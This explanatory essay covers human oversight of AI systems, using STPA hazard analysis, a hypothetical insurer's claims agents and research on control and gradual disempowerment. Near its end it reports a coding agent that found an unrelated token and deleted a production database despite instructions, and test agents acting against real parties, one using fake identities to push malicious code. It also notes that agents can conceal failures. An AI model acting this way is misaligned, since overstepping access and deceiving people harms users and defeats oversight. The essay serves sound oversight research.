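# What Human Oversight of AI Systems Should Cover: Individual Actions and System-Level Effects

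## What oversight is, and what a single action cannot show

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of people assigned to monitor it and to intervene, or have others intervene, to reduce harm. A radiologist who checks a scan that software has flagged is doing oversight, and so is a safety officer who reads monthly error figures and has the authority to switch a tool off. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, and companies also rely on oversight for many other systems.

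They rely on it especially for AI agents, which plan, act through tools and adjust to the results over several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Evaluation tends to mean reading the system's output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers who work with agents, notes that researchers treat reviewing outputs as key to overseeing any AI system. It also notes that most of the literature either tests people on artificial checking tasks or stays conceptual, so little of it describes how people oversee AI at work.

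Output review can be excellent and still miss things that no single output contains.

### Oversight and control

The words "oversight" and "control" overlap in ordinary use, and two recent papers separate them differently. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them by timing and level. Control covers the operational measures that people set before a system runs, or apply while it runs, to prevent a failure, such as a programmed limit, a shutdown procedure, or a person who must approve each decision. Oversight covers what happens afterwards or at the level of policy, such as audits, incident reports, liability and management review. It finds and repairs failures and gives people reasons to avoid new ones, but it can prevent a failure directly only through a control. The distinction draws partly on research on company boards, where control means the capacity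 to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching what others do.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead defines oversight by its purpose. Its working definition, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Interventions range from correcting one output to redesigning the system. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, an employee who happens to notice a mistake is not doing oversight in this sense, since nobody gave them the job, the training or the time.

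Manheim and Homewood's scheme classes most real-time intervention, such as a radiologist overriding a false alarm, as control, whereas Gaube and colleagues treat it as a central case of oversight. But Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors a running system and steps in, and they concede that some arrangements blur the border, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Their example is a production line with a human quality inspector. The inspector oversees the system from outside if it is defined as the machines alone, but is a control within it if the definition includes the inspector. They leave that choice to management and ask that somebody state it clearly.

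Official European usage is closer to that of Gaube and colleagues. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for supervision by a person, typically one with authority to influence the system. It excludes performance monitoring and engineering decisions, even when the same person does them. Baum and Langer, who co-wrote that paper, later co-wrote the 2026 framework, which does count monitoring a model's performance and retraining it. The wider usage seems better for anyone who has to assign the work, because a task left out of every description of oversight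 may not get done.

The terms "oversight" and "control" are both useful if they name different things. Oversight is work that people do, while a control is an operational measure, set beforehand or applied in real time, that prevents a failure. A claims handler who blocks a payment is using a control to carry out oversight. A spending cap in the software is also a control, but it works whether or not anyone is watching.

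Sterz and colleagues name four things a human overseer needs to be effective: causal power (an action is available that would avert the harm), epistemic access (the person knows enough about the situation and about what to do), self-control, and fitting intentions. Epistemic access is the condition most at risk when people review single cases, because a reviewer can have complete power over a decision without knowing anything about the pattern it belongs to.

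### In, on and above the loop

A second set of terms describes where the person stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A human *on the loop* lets the system act, watches it and can step in. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records both terms in roughly these senses. A human *above the loop* (some writers prefer "over") sets objectives and limits and reviews how the system performs as a whole. The EU expert group's wording in *Human Agency and Oversight* includes a similar term, "human in command", which also covers the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects. The same text extends "on the loop" to include intervention during design, so a contract or policy that uses these terms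 should define them.

Manheim and Homewood classify a human in the loop as control, a human above the loop as oversight, and a human on the loop as a form of active oversight.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of each decision is the strongest and slowest form of oversight and degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises, while review from above the loop scales well but "sees individual harm late". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how rubber-stamping develops: after enough requests for permission to continue, people who use agents stop paying close attention to what they approve.

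The labels also don't specify what the person can see, and without knowing that, we learn little from hearing that a company has a "human in the loop". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act in digital and physical settings, notes that this person may be setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction or inspecting a finished product, with different information each time. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later tool call.

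### Three layers in a radiology department

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, according to what the overseer monitors and what they can change. Their most detailed example is a hospital where software looks for bleeding and other acute problems in head CT scans, marks suspect regions and gives probability scores.

| Layer | Who watches | What they look at, and when | What they can do |
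|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | Flags, scores and images for one patient, during the shift | Override or ignore the output, re-examine the image, seek a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly and after incidents or updates | Recalibrate or retrain the model, limit its use, suspend it |
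| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse event notices and departures from approved use, periodically and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

People in the loop and on the loop work mainly in the real-time layer, while people above the loop work mostly in the systemic layer. Compliance oversight covers whether the hospital and the vendor meet their legal and contractual duties, which is separate from whether the software reads scans well.

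Information has to pass between the layers. A radiologist who keeps seeing false alarms can override each one but cannot retrain the model, so she reports the pattern to the people who can. In the worked example, a clinical lead then suspends the software for the affected kinds of case and reports to the vendor. This works only for patterns a radiologist can notice, and she could correct every error she meets without learning that the errors cluster. Gaube and colleagues explicitly give the systemic layer the job of finding risks "not visible at the individual case level", such as systematic bias against some groups of patients.

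Systemic tools can fail too, and one of the failures listed in the same example is aggregation that hides clinically meaningful errors. The monthly miss rate can hold steady even when the software misses a patient's bleed, so tracking that rate does not help that patient.

### An insurer with 10,000 claims a week

A hypothetical insurer uses three AI agents. The intake agent reads a claimant's documents and builds a file, the assessment agent decides how much, if anything, the insurer owes, and the payment agent pays. Together they decide 10,000 claims a week. Ten human reviewers each read 40 of those claims, drawn at random.

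A decision counts as wrong here if a careful examiner with all the documents would change it. We assume that 2% of decisions are wrong overall, with an error rate of 1.5% among the 9,000 ordinary claims and 6.5% among the 1,000 claims from people with irregular incomes, such as freelancers and seasonal workers. The insurer does not know these figures, but we give them so that readers can compare the truth with what the reviewers can see.

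| Per week | Ordinary claims | Irregular incomes | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 1.5% | 6.5% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions | 135 | 65 | 200 |
| Claims one reviewer reads, on average | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions one reviewer meets, on average | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.8 |

A reviewer therefore sees, on average, less than one wrong decision a week (40 × 0.02 = 0.8). The chance of seeing none is 0.98 to the power 40, or about 45%, so even a reviewer with perfect judgement finds nothing wrong in nearly half of all weeks. Together, the ten reviewers read 400 claims and see about 8 of the 200 wrong decisions, leaving about 192 that nobody reads.

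The gap between the two groups is even harder to see. A reviewer sees a wrong decision about someone with an irregular income roughly once every four weeks, and one about an ordinary claimant roughly once a fortnight. If she goes by memory, she will conclude that the errors mostly affect ordinary claimants. She would be right about the count, which is 135 against 65, but the error rate is more than four times as high among claimants with irregular incomes, who are the smaller group. To find the rates, she would also have to count the correct decisions for each group, over far more claims than she reads in a week. She would need statistics to work out how many more.

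Reviewers are also unlikely to judge every case correctly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed them. If the insurer's reviewers recognise half the wrong decisions they read, each finds one every two and a half weeks.

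### Four things an overseer can examine

**An individual action** is one output, decision or tool call that a reviewer could approve, change or block on its own. For the insurer, it might be the refusal of one claim. The evidence is the action and everything it should have been based on: the policy, the claimant's documents and the log of what the agents did. Reading cases is the right method here, provided the reviewer can see the step where the error occurred. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not catch agents' errors reliably. Agents can misrepresent what a tool returned, or report on their work in a way that conceals a failure. If the intake agent has misread the amount on an invoice, the decision will look sound to a reviewer who sees only the finished file, even though it is based on the wrong amount.

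**An aggregate effect** is a property of many actions taken together, such as the insurer's 2% error rate or the five-point gap between its two groups of claimants. The evidence for such an effect is a record of decisions across all the groups, with the correct answer for at least a sample of those decisions.

Psychologists have studied why a single case so rarely shows unequal treatment in their research on how people judge discrimination. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, observe that the contrast cases an observer needs are often missing. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how the same civil servant treats everybody else. Group membership also tends to coincide with other possible explanations, as when a rejected tenant had weaker proof of income as well as a different religion. A reviewer at the insurer who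 reads a refused claim from a freelance musician has both problems. The claim may really be poorly documented, and the comparable claim from a salaried employee is with a colleague or, far more probably, not being reviewed by anyone.

The layout of information also affects whether people notice discrimination. Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, reports on studies in which students received sex, performance and salary data for an imaginary company that discriminated in all ten departments. Students who saw the data in one large table were much more likely to spot the discrimination than those who saw one department at a time. A related experiment, *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, found that people easily noticed when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less, but had more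 trouble when the ranking within each department looked right and the underpayment was only a matter of degree. These are small paper exercises, some decades old, and none involved overseeing an AI system. Still, the participants had an easier task than the insurer's reviewers do, because even those who saw one department at a time had men and women side by side, whereas a claims reviewer sees only one person.

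A reviewer's hunch is also a poor substitute for the table. Jakob and colleagues ran five studies of pay-raise decisions. In most of them, participants learned a rule for who deserved a raise and then flagged decisions that might be biased. Expectations about who the typical victim is changed how readily people suspected discrimination, but did not explain how well they told suspect decisions from fair ones. A reviewer who expects the system to be unfair to freelancers may well flag more of their claims than one who doesn't, even if the error rate is the same.

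**Emergent behaviour** arises from interaction between parts and is absent when each part runs alone. Mitchell and colleagues write that it can arise in systems with several agents when an agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or doesn't ask for information it needs itself. Suppose the insurer's intake agent condenses a year of bank statements into one average monthly income, and the assessment agent checks claims for lost earnings against that figure. The average is accurate, and the assessment agent checks correctly against the figure it is given, but together the two agents refuse the claim of a freelancer who lost the best month of her year. A reviewer who reads the file sees a claim far above the stated income, so the refusal looks reasonable.

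The evidence of this fault is in the messages between the agents and in the fact that the assessment agent approves the claim when given the full statements. Case review shows neither unless the reviewer goes back to the statements. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight, their paper's main subject, may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that such systems might need limits built in before deployment.

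A **design assumption** is something the designers took to be true about the system, its users or its surroundings, on which safety depends. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose oversight assumes that a driver is present to take over when rain or a failed sensor makes the system unsafe. If someone starts using the car to transport children without a driver, that safeguard is gone, even though the software has not changed and each journey may go well. In a variant of the example, the car instead pulls over and awaits instructions. That works if an observer notices the stopped car, but it may not work on a delivery run with nobody inside.

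Overseers can detect a failed assumption by comparing a written record of it with facts about how people use the system now, but a log of actions rarely contains either. The insurer's designers assumed that an average month represents a claimant's income. This is true for most of the 9,000 ordinary claimants but not for many of the other 1,000. Reviewers can't easily notice the problem, because the file they read has a single box for monthly income and so is built on the same assumption.

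In this example, one fault appears in all four places. A false assumption about income shaped how two agents exchange information, the exchange produces a gap between groups, and the gap consists of refusals that a reviewer could overturn one at a time. If people with irregular incomes had the ordinary error rate, they would receive 15 wrong decisions a week instead of 65. Reviewers read 4% of claims, so they can expect to see 2 of the 50 extra errors. Overturning those two is worth doing for the people concerned, but the other 48 remain, and 50 more follow the next week.

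The ten reviewers also have limited time. Hours they use to check single claims are not available for the gap, the messages between agents or the income box, though software could do some of the watching. Anyone who sets up oversight of such a system, or judges whether it is adequate, must therefore decide which of these four things a human needs to watch, and how.

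## Drawing the system's boundary and listing its hazards

To decide what people should watch, someone has to list what could go wrong, and the list depends on what they count as the system. If the insurer counts only its assessment agent, the list will contain the agent's mistakes with the files it receives. It will not include the freelancer's refused claim for lost earnings, because the agent checked that claim correctly against the income figure in the file.

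Engineers who work on aircraft, chemical plants and other dangerous systems have dealt with this problem for decades. Many of them treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations that run it.

### Why reliable parts can make an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A part is reliable if it meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned events that cause an unacceptable loss.

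The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why reliability is not sufficient. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, sensors in them produced a spurious signal, which was normal for that design. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe this loss in a handbook for engineers, along with a less serious case from the ferries of Washington State. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars as designed, and tow trucks had to haul them ashore.

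A system can also be safe without being reliable, because engineers can design it to stop in a harmless state when a part breaks. Safety also depends on the system's surroundings in a way that reliability does not. Leveson's *Safety-III* gives the example of a gun, which is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert but more dangerous to fire in the mall. Similarly, a model that reads documents may be equally accurate whether a company uses it to sort post or to refuse claims, but its errors do far more harm when it refuses claims.

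Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), builds on this. Older models describe an accident as a chain of failures, so the natural remedy is to strengthen a part or add a spare. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system within its safety constraints, the limits needed to avoid harm. A *controller*, which can be a person, an organisation or software, acts on a process and gets feedback from it. The controller relies on a *process model*, its representation of the process. The lander's software had a wrong process model, in which the craft was already on the ground. Leveson counts laws, insurance and workplace culture as control, along with limits in software, so much of what Manheim and Homewood call oversight is control in her sense.

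In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies these ideas to AI. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of it. (The abilities to affect and observe the process roughly match the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of a human overseer.) One of Dobbe's examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families ran up large debts and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the model of the process should have included how a wrong accusation affects a household. The authorities could then have set constraints to rule out unjustified accusations, including a proper way for families to contest them.

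### Step one: losses and hazards

Leveson built STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) on STAMP to find hazards before they cause an accident. Analysts can apply its four steps to a system that is still being designed or to one already running.

The first step starts with the stakeholders, the people who run the system or whom it affects. Analysts ask what each of them values and turn the answers into losses. For the insurer, a short list might be:

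- L-1: A claimant goes without money that the policy owes them.
- L-2: The insurer pays money that it does not owe.
- L-3: A claimant's private documents reach people who have no right to see them.

The next step is to list the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a plant that releases toxic chemicals. Whether anyone is hurt depends partly on the wind, but the release is the hazard because the plant's designers can control it and can't control the wind. At the insurer, the hazard is a wrong refusal. Whether it leads to a loss depends partly on the claimant's circumstances, since a claimant with time and a lawyer may win the money on appeal, while another may give up.

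| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| H-1: The claims system refuses or underpays a claim that the policy covers | L-1 |
| H-2: The claims system pays a claim that the policy does not cover | L-2 |
| H-3: The claims system keeps deciding a type of claim after its error rate for some group of claimants has passed an agreed limit, say 3% | L-1, L-2 |
| H-4: The claims system sends a claimant's documents to someone with no right to them | L-3 |

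Each entry describes the whole system. "The file contains only an average income" would be a poor entry because it is one cause of H-1. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who begin with causes overlook less obvious causes. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because it doesn't specify the danger, and against listing more than about seven to ten hazards. H-3 would be easy to leave out of a list built from individual actions, since no single decision can break an error-rate limit.

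Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint. H-3, for example, means the system must stop deciding a type of claim once the error rate passes the limit. Analysts also add constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. If the system wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer must find out and correct the decision while the money can still help the claimant.

### Step two: the control structure

The second step is to diagram who or what controls the system, with authority running down and feedback running up. Suppose the insurer's diagram looks like this, from the top down.

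| Controller | What it can do | What it is told |
|---|---|---|
| Claims director | Change the rules, suspend automated decisions for a type of claim | Total claims paid and refused, every four weeks |
| Ten reviewers | Uphold or overturn a single decision | The finished files of the claims they read |
| Assessment agent | Approve, reduce or refuse a claim | The file, with one figure for monthly income |
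| Payment agent | Send money | The bank's confirmation |

The intake agent supplies information to the assessment agent and is not a controller here. Analysts draw this flow of information as a separate kind of arrow.

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or feedback sent to someone who cannot act on it. The insurer has both flaws. The director can suspend a type of claim but gets no error rates, overall or by group, and so cannot tell when H-3 has occurred. The reviewers find errors, but the diagram has no arrow carrying their findings to anyone who could change what the intake agent puts in the file.

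An arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that anyone uses it or obeys the orders sent through it.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

Analysts next ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen, and the insurer has an example of each.

| How the action goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The director does not suspend automated decisions on lost-earnings claims when their error rate for freelancers is above the limit | H-3 |
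| Taking it is harmful | The assessment agent refuses a lost-earnings claim when the claimant's bank statements support it | H-1 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The payment agent sends money before a reviewer has finished checking a claim picked for review | H-2 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The director lifts a suspension before anyone has corrected the cause of the errors | H-3 |

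Refusing a claim is often right, so each example states the circumstances that make the action harmful. These have to be the actual circumstances rather than what the agent believes. "The agent refuses the claim when it wrongly takes the claimant's income to be steady" mixes the action with its cause, the agent's mistaken belief. Analysts look for causes in the fourth step.

STPA is a worst-case method, so a hazard stays on the list even if a safeguard against it already exists. Wrong refusals at the insurer stay listed even though human reviewers can overturn them, and the analysts then ask whether that safeguard is good enough. Here it is not, because the reviewers read only 4% of claims.

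### Step four: loss scenarios

In the last step, analysts work backwards from each unsafe control action to find out why it might happen. They also look for ways a correct action might have no effect.

Suppose a freelance wedding photographer claims for lost earnings after an injury keeps her from working in June. She earns €36,000 a year, €9,000 of it in June. The assessment agent compares €9,000 with her average of €3,000 a month and refuses the claim, even though her bank statements support it. Both agents have done what their specifications require, and a more accurate model in either place would produce the same refusal. The claim is refused because the design gives the assessment agent no way to learn what she earns in June, so the remedy is to require that the file show earnings for the period of the claim.

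In a second scenario, the director suspends automated decisions too late. The four-weekly report does include error rates for each group, but a committee doesn't meet to discuss them until a week later. A fault that began just after one report could then run for five weeks. At the earlier example's rate of 50 extra wrong decisions a week, it would cause 250, of which the reviewers would have read about ten.

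The director's order might also have no effect. If the payment agent works from a queue, it may keep acting on decisions made before the suspension, and someone has to decide whether the order covers those decisions.

### Coding agents inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to a generic frontier AI company that lets AI agents write code for its own systems. They asked whether people could still constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They had no inside access to any company and worked from public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, making assumptions where needed. They assumed that the company already had substantial safeguards, such as automated monitoring and human review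 of code before it goes into use.

One of their methods was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a description. An analyst normally applies it to a "concept of operations", a document that sets out who controls what, with what authority and feedback. AI companies do not publish one, so the researchers wrote one from the public sources. They modelled the control structure it described and recorded missing information instead of guessing it. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as whistleblower accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown.

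The first pass produced about 50 findings on completeness and consistency. The documents gave plenty of detail on monitoring and enforcement, and most findings there were about whether the measures are sufficient, for example whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with an agent. On who sets policy and coordinates the work, the documents gave much less:

- Four control actions had no named executor: looking after the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter, pausing or restricting the system, and reporting incidents. The assessments and summaries correspond to legal duties, so outsiders could expect to be able to check who performs them.
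- The documents specified the controls that enforce rules on access, permitted commands and sandboxing (running an agent in a restricted environment), but not who writes those rules. Code review does not fill the gap, because it checks each change separately and not what the changes add up to.
- One named controller had authority to expand deployment, and none had authority to contract it.

A company may well have people who do all these things without mentioning them in public, so the findings show only what an outsider cannot verify, not that nobody is in charge. The insurer could still easily run the same check on its own policy. If the policy names who may give the agents a new type of claim but not who may take one away, an overseer who discovers H-3 won't know whom to contact.

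The STPA part of the study had three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. One hazard was that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. One unsafe control action was a shutdown order that the safety team gives too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. The researchers say this can happen because the team sees the need to act but has to go through a slow decision procedure, or because the warning signal sits in a queue or gets lost. The stop command works in both cases, so testing it would not reveal the problem, but comparing the time from warning to shutdown with the time an agent needs to do damage would.

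Carlucci and colleagues also used a third method, FRAM, to study how ordinary variation in people's work can gradually weaken safeguards. They conclude that testing the model alone would not have produced any of their findings. That seems right, since the findings concern delays, job descriptions and authority, which are not in the model. The researchers say they have not confirmed whether the hazards occur in practice, and doing so would require a company's own operating data.

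### How far out to draw the boundary

The insurer could draw its boundary in at least five places, and each wider one brings in hazards that the narrower ones leave out.

| Boundary | What it takes in | A hazard that becomes visible | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model inside the assessment agent | It misreads policy wording | The model's developer |
| Deployment | The three agents, the files and the reviewers | Correct averages lead to wrong refusals | The insurer's engineers and claims staff |
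| Organisation | Managers, budgets, targets and contracts | A cost target halves the time for review | The insurer's board |
| Market | Other insurers that use the same agents | Every insurer refuses the same freelancers | The vendor, the insurance regulator |
| Society | Courts, the labour market, politics | People lose the means to influence institutions that decide about them | Legislatures, in part |

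Analysts cannot find system-level hazards by examining the parts more closely. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson uses the example of an automatic door. The door by itself has one obvious hazard, closing on somebody. Failing to open is also a hazard if the door is in a building that may catch fire, and opening between stations is a hazard if the door is on a train.

Dobbe makes a similar point about predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. Developers who draw the boundary around the model may adjust its outputs to meet some measure of fairness. But officers can still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily, and those arrests become data for the next version of the model. If the boundary includes the police force, the developers have to consider this feedback loop before they sell the tool.

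The argument for including the rest of the organisation comes from accidents such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987, which killed 193 people. The ship sailed with its bow doors open while the crew member who should have closed them was asleep. Leveson, drawing on an analysis by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, points to decisions made much earlier by people in different departments who did not know how their choices would combine. The car deck had no dividers to stop water from spreading, and the captain had no indicator light for the doors. The port's ramp did not fit the ship, so the crew had filled ballast tanks to lower the bow.

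Leveson draws the boundary around the conditions that the system's designers have some control over, because it makes no sense to hold them responsible for anything else. She adds that somebody should analyse the larger system too, partly because a hazard that is hard to remove in one place may be easier to remove in another. Carlucci and colleagues limited their analysis to the developer. They accept that society has more at stake than the developer does, but argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements that anyone could act on.

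Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for the widest boundary in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI replaces most human labour and decision-making, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to do what its citizens want. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of further replacement, so people's loss of influence in one area speeds up their loss in others. Humans could permanently lose control over society even if no AI system tries to seize power.

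Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and they expect competition to penalise companies that keep strict human oversight. An insurer that replaced its claims staff might have a perfect record on H-1 to H-4 and still contribute to the process, as might its competitors. The process might not show up in ordinary economic figures, because growth could be strong throughout.

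One objection is that nobody can answer for a system that wide. An insurer's safety officer has no authority over the tax base, and neither does anyone at an AI company. STPA needs at least one controller to start. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to classify the ways people can lose control of AI, and it lists systems with no single controller among the cases it has not yet fully addressed. Kulveit and colleagues themselves write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

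The objection is a good reason to keep gradual disempowerment off a safety officer's task list, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. Kulveit and colleagues rely on reasoning, not measurement, but they identify something that no company-level analysis would pick up. A workable compromise is for each organisation to take responsibility for the hazards it can control and share what it knows about the others. Leveson expects this of chemical plants, whose designers do not run the local emergency services but should give them the information they need to prepare. The insurer could tell its regulator which vendor's agents it uses, how many claims they decide, and how often they refuse each group of claimants. With the same figures from every insurer, the regulator could see whether insurers across the whole market are refusing freelancers' claims.

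### How far to trust the list

Two competent teams could analyse the insurer and identify different hazards. Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that no tools exist for identifying hazards, so the work depends on knowledge of the field and subjective judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would get different results from the same documents. They think the methods make such judgements open to inspection but cannot remove them. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that the reliability of some methods used in healthcare has proved low. They compared two methods other than STPA, so this evidence is only indirect. It is still a reason to have two teams do the first step separately and compare their lists.

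It also matters who is on the team. Dobbe warns that safety methods always impose power relationships, and wants vulnerable people to take part. If the insurer's finance department drew up the list of losses alone, it would certainly include L-2 but might leave out L-1.

Nothing guarantees that the list is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but that applies only to the ways a given action can go wrong, not to actions the analysts left out of the diagram or circumstances they did not consider. They also report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. However, Leveson developed the method, and a wider set of comparisons is less one-sided. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, which deals with autonomous ships, reports that two studies found that STPA covers the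 most important hazards for such ships. Others recommend combining it with older techniques, and a comparison of four methods on automatic car brakes found advantages and disadvantages in each. STPA looks like a sensible first choice for a system of interacting agents and people, along with a conventional check for parts that may break.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes a more modest case for the method, arguing that without some systematic procedure nobody can be highly confident of having found every significant risk. Some protections also work against causes nobody has foreseen. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. The insurer's equivalent would be an easy way to appeal to a person who reads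 the original documents, which would help the photographer whether or not anyone had foreseen the problem with averages.

Finally, STPA's steps do not show which hazards to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, which takes account of how bad an outcome is but not how often it happens. Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked because the public record has no data on frequency, and any numbers would have looked more precise than they were. The insurer, however, could check the bank statements for a sample of refused claims and estimate how many refusals the averages cause. Without such an estimate, a fault that wrongly refuses dozens of claims every week would rank no higher than one that has never happened, if both lead to L-1.

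## Choosing which single actions a person reviews

A list of hazards is not enough to decide which actions a person should approve. If every claim needs a file, a decision and a payment, the insurer's agents take up to 30,000 steps a week, but its ten reviewers can check only a few hundred. They should use that time to approve or reject in advance the actions that could cause irreversible harm, because monitoring detects such harm only after it has happened.

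### A deleted database and a refused contribution

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Jer Crane, the founder, described the incident about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It searched for others and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane had not known that it could also delete data. The agent used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored alongside the data. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that nobody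 had requested, but nothing made it stop and ask before sending the command.

The next day was a Saturday, and rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered everything, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on the company's blog. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion command sent directly to its servers took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to those commands too.

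That delay may well protect customers better than an approval prompt would have. The agent's command identified the data by a string of letters and digits and did not contain the word "production". The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and a busy developer asked to approve the command could easily have made the same guess. The recovery also came too late to help the rental firms on Saturday, so an action should count as reversible only if someone can undo it before it harms anyone.

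Three months later, a reviewer did stop an agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models attack simulated computer networks. It had given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but the project's human maintainer rejected the code.

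AISI's security team noticed the activity only afterward, from unusual network traffic, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. According to SC Media, another person had warned the maintainer about malware in the contribution, which is help that most reviewers lack. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. We can't infer from one success how often reviewers miss such things, but here the approval step, unlike AISI's monitoring, came before the harm.

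### Four questions about an action

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate with three outcomes. Software blocks some actions outright, allows others, and sends the rest to a person, depending on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually. These criteria leave out whether a person can answer in time, and whether that person would recognise a bad action. With both added, the procedure has four questions:

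1. Can someone undo the action before it harms anybody? If so, let the agent proceed and check its work afterwards.
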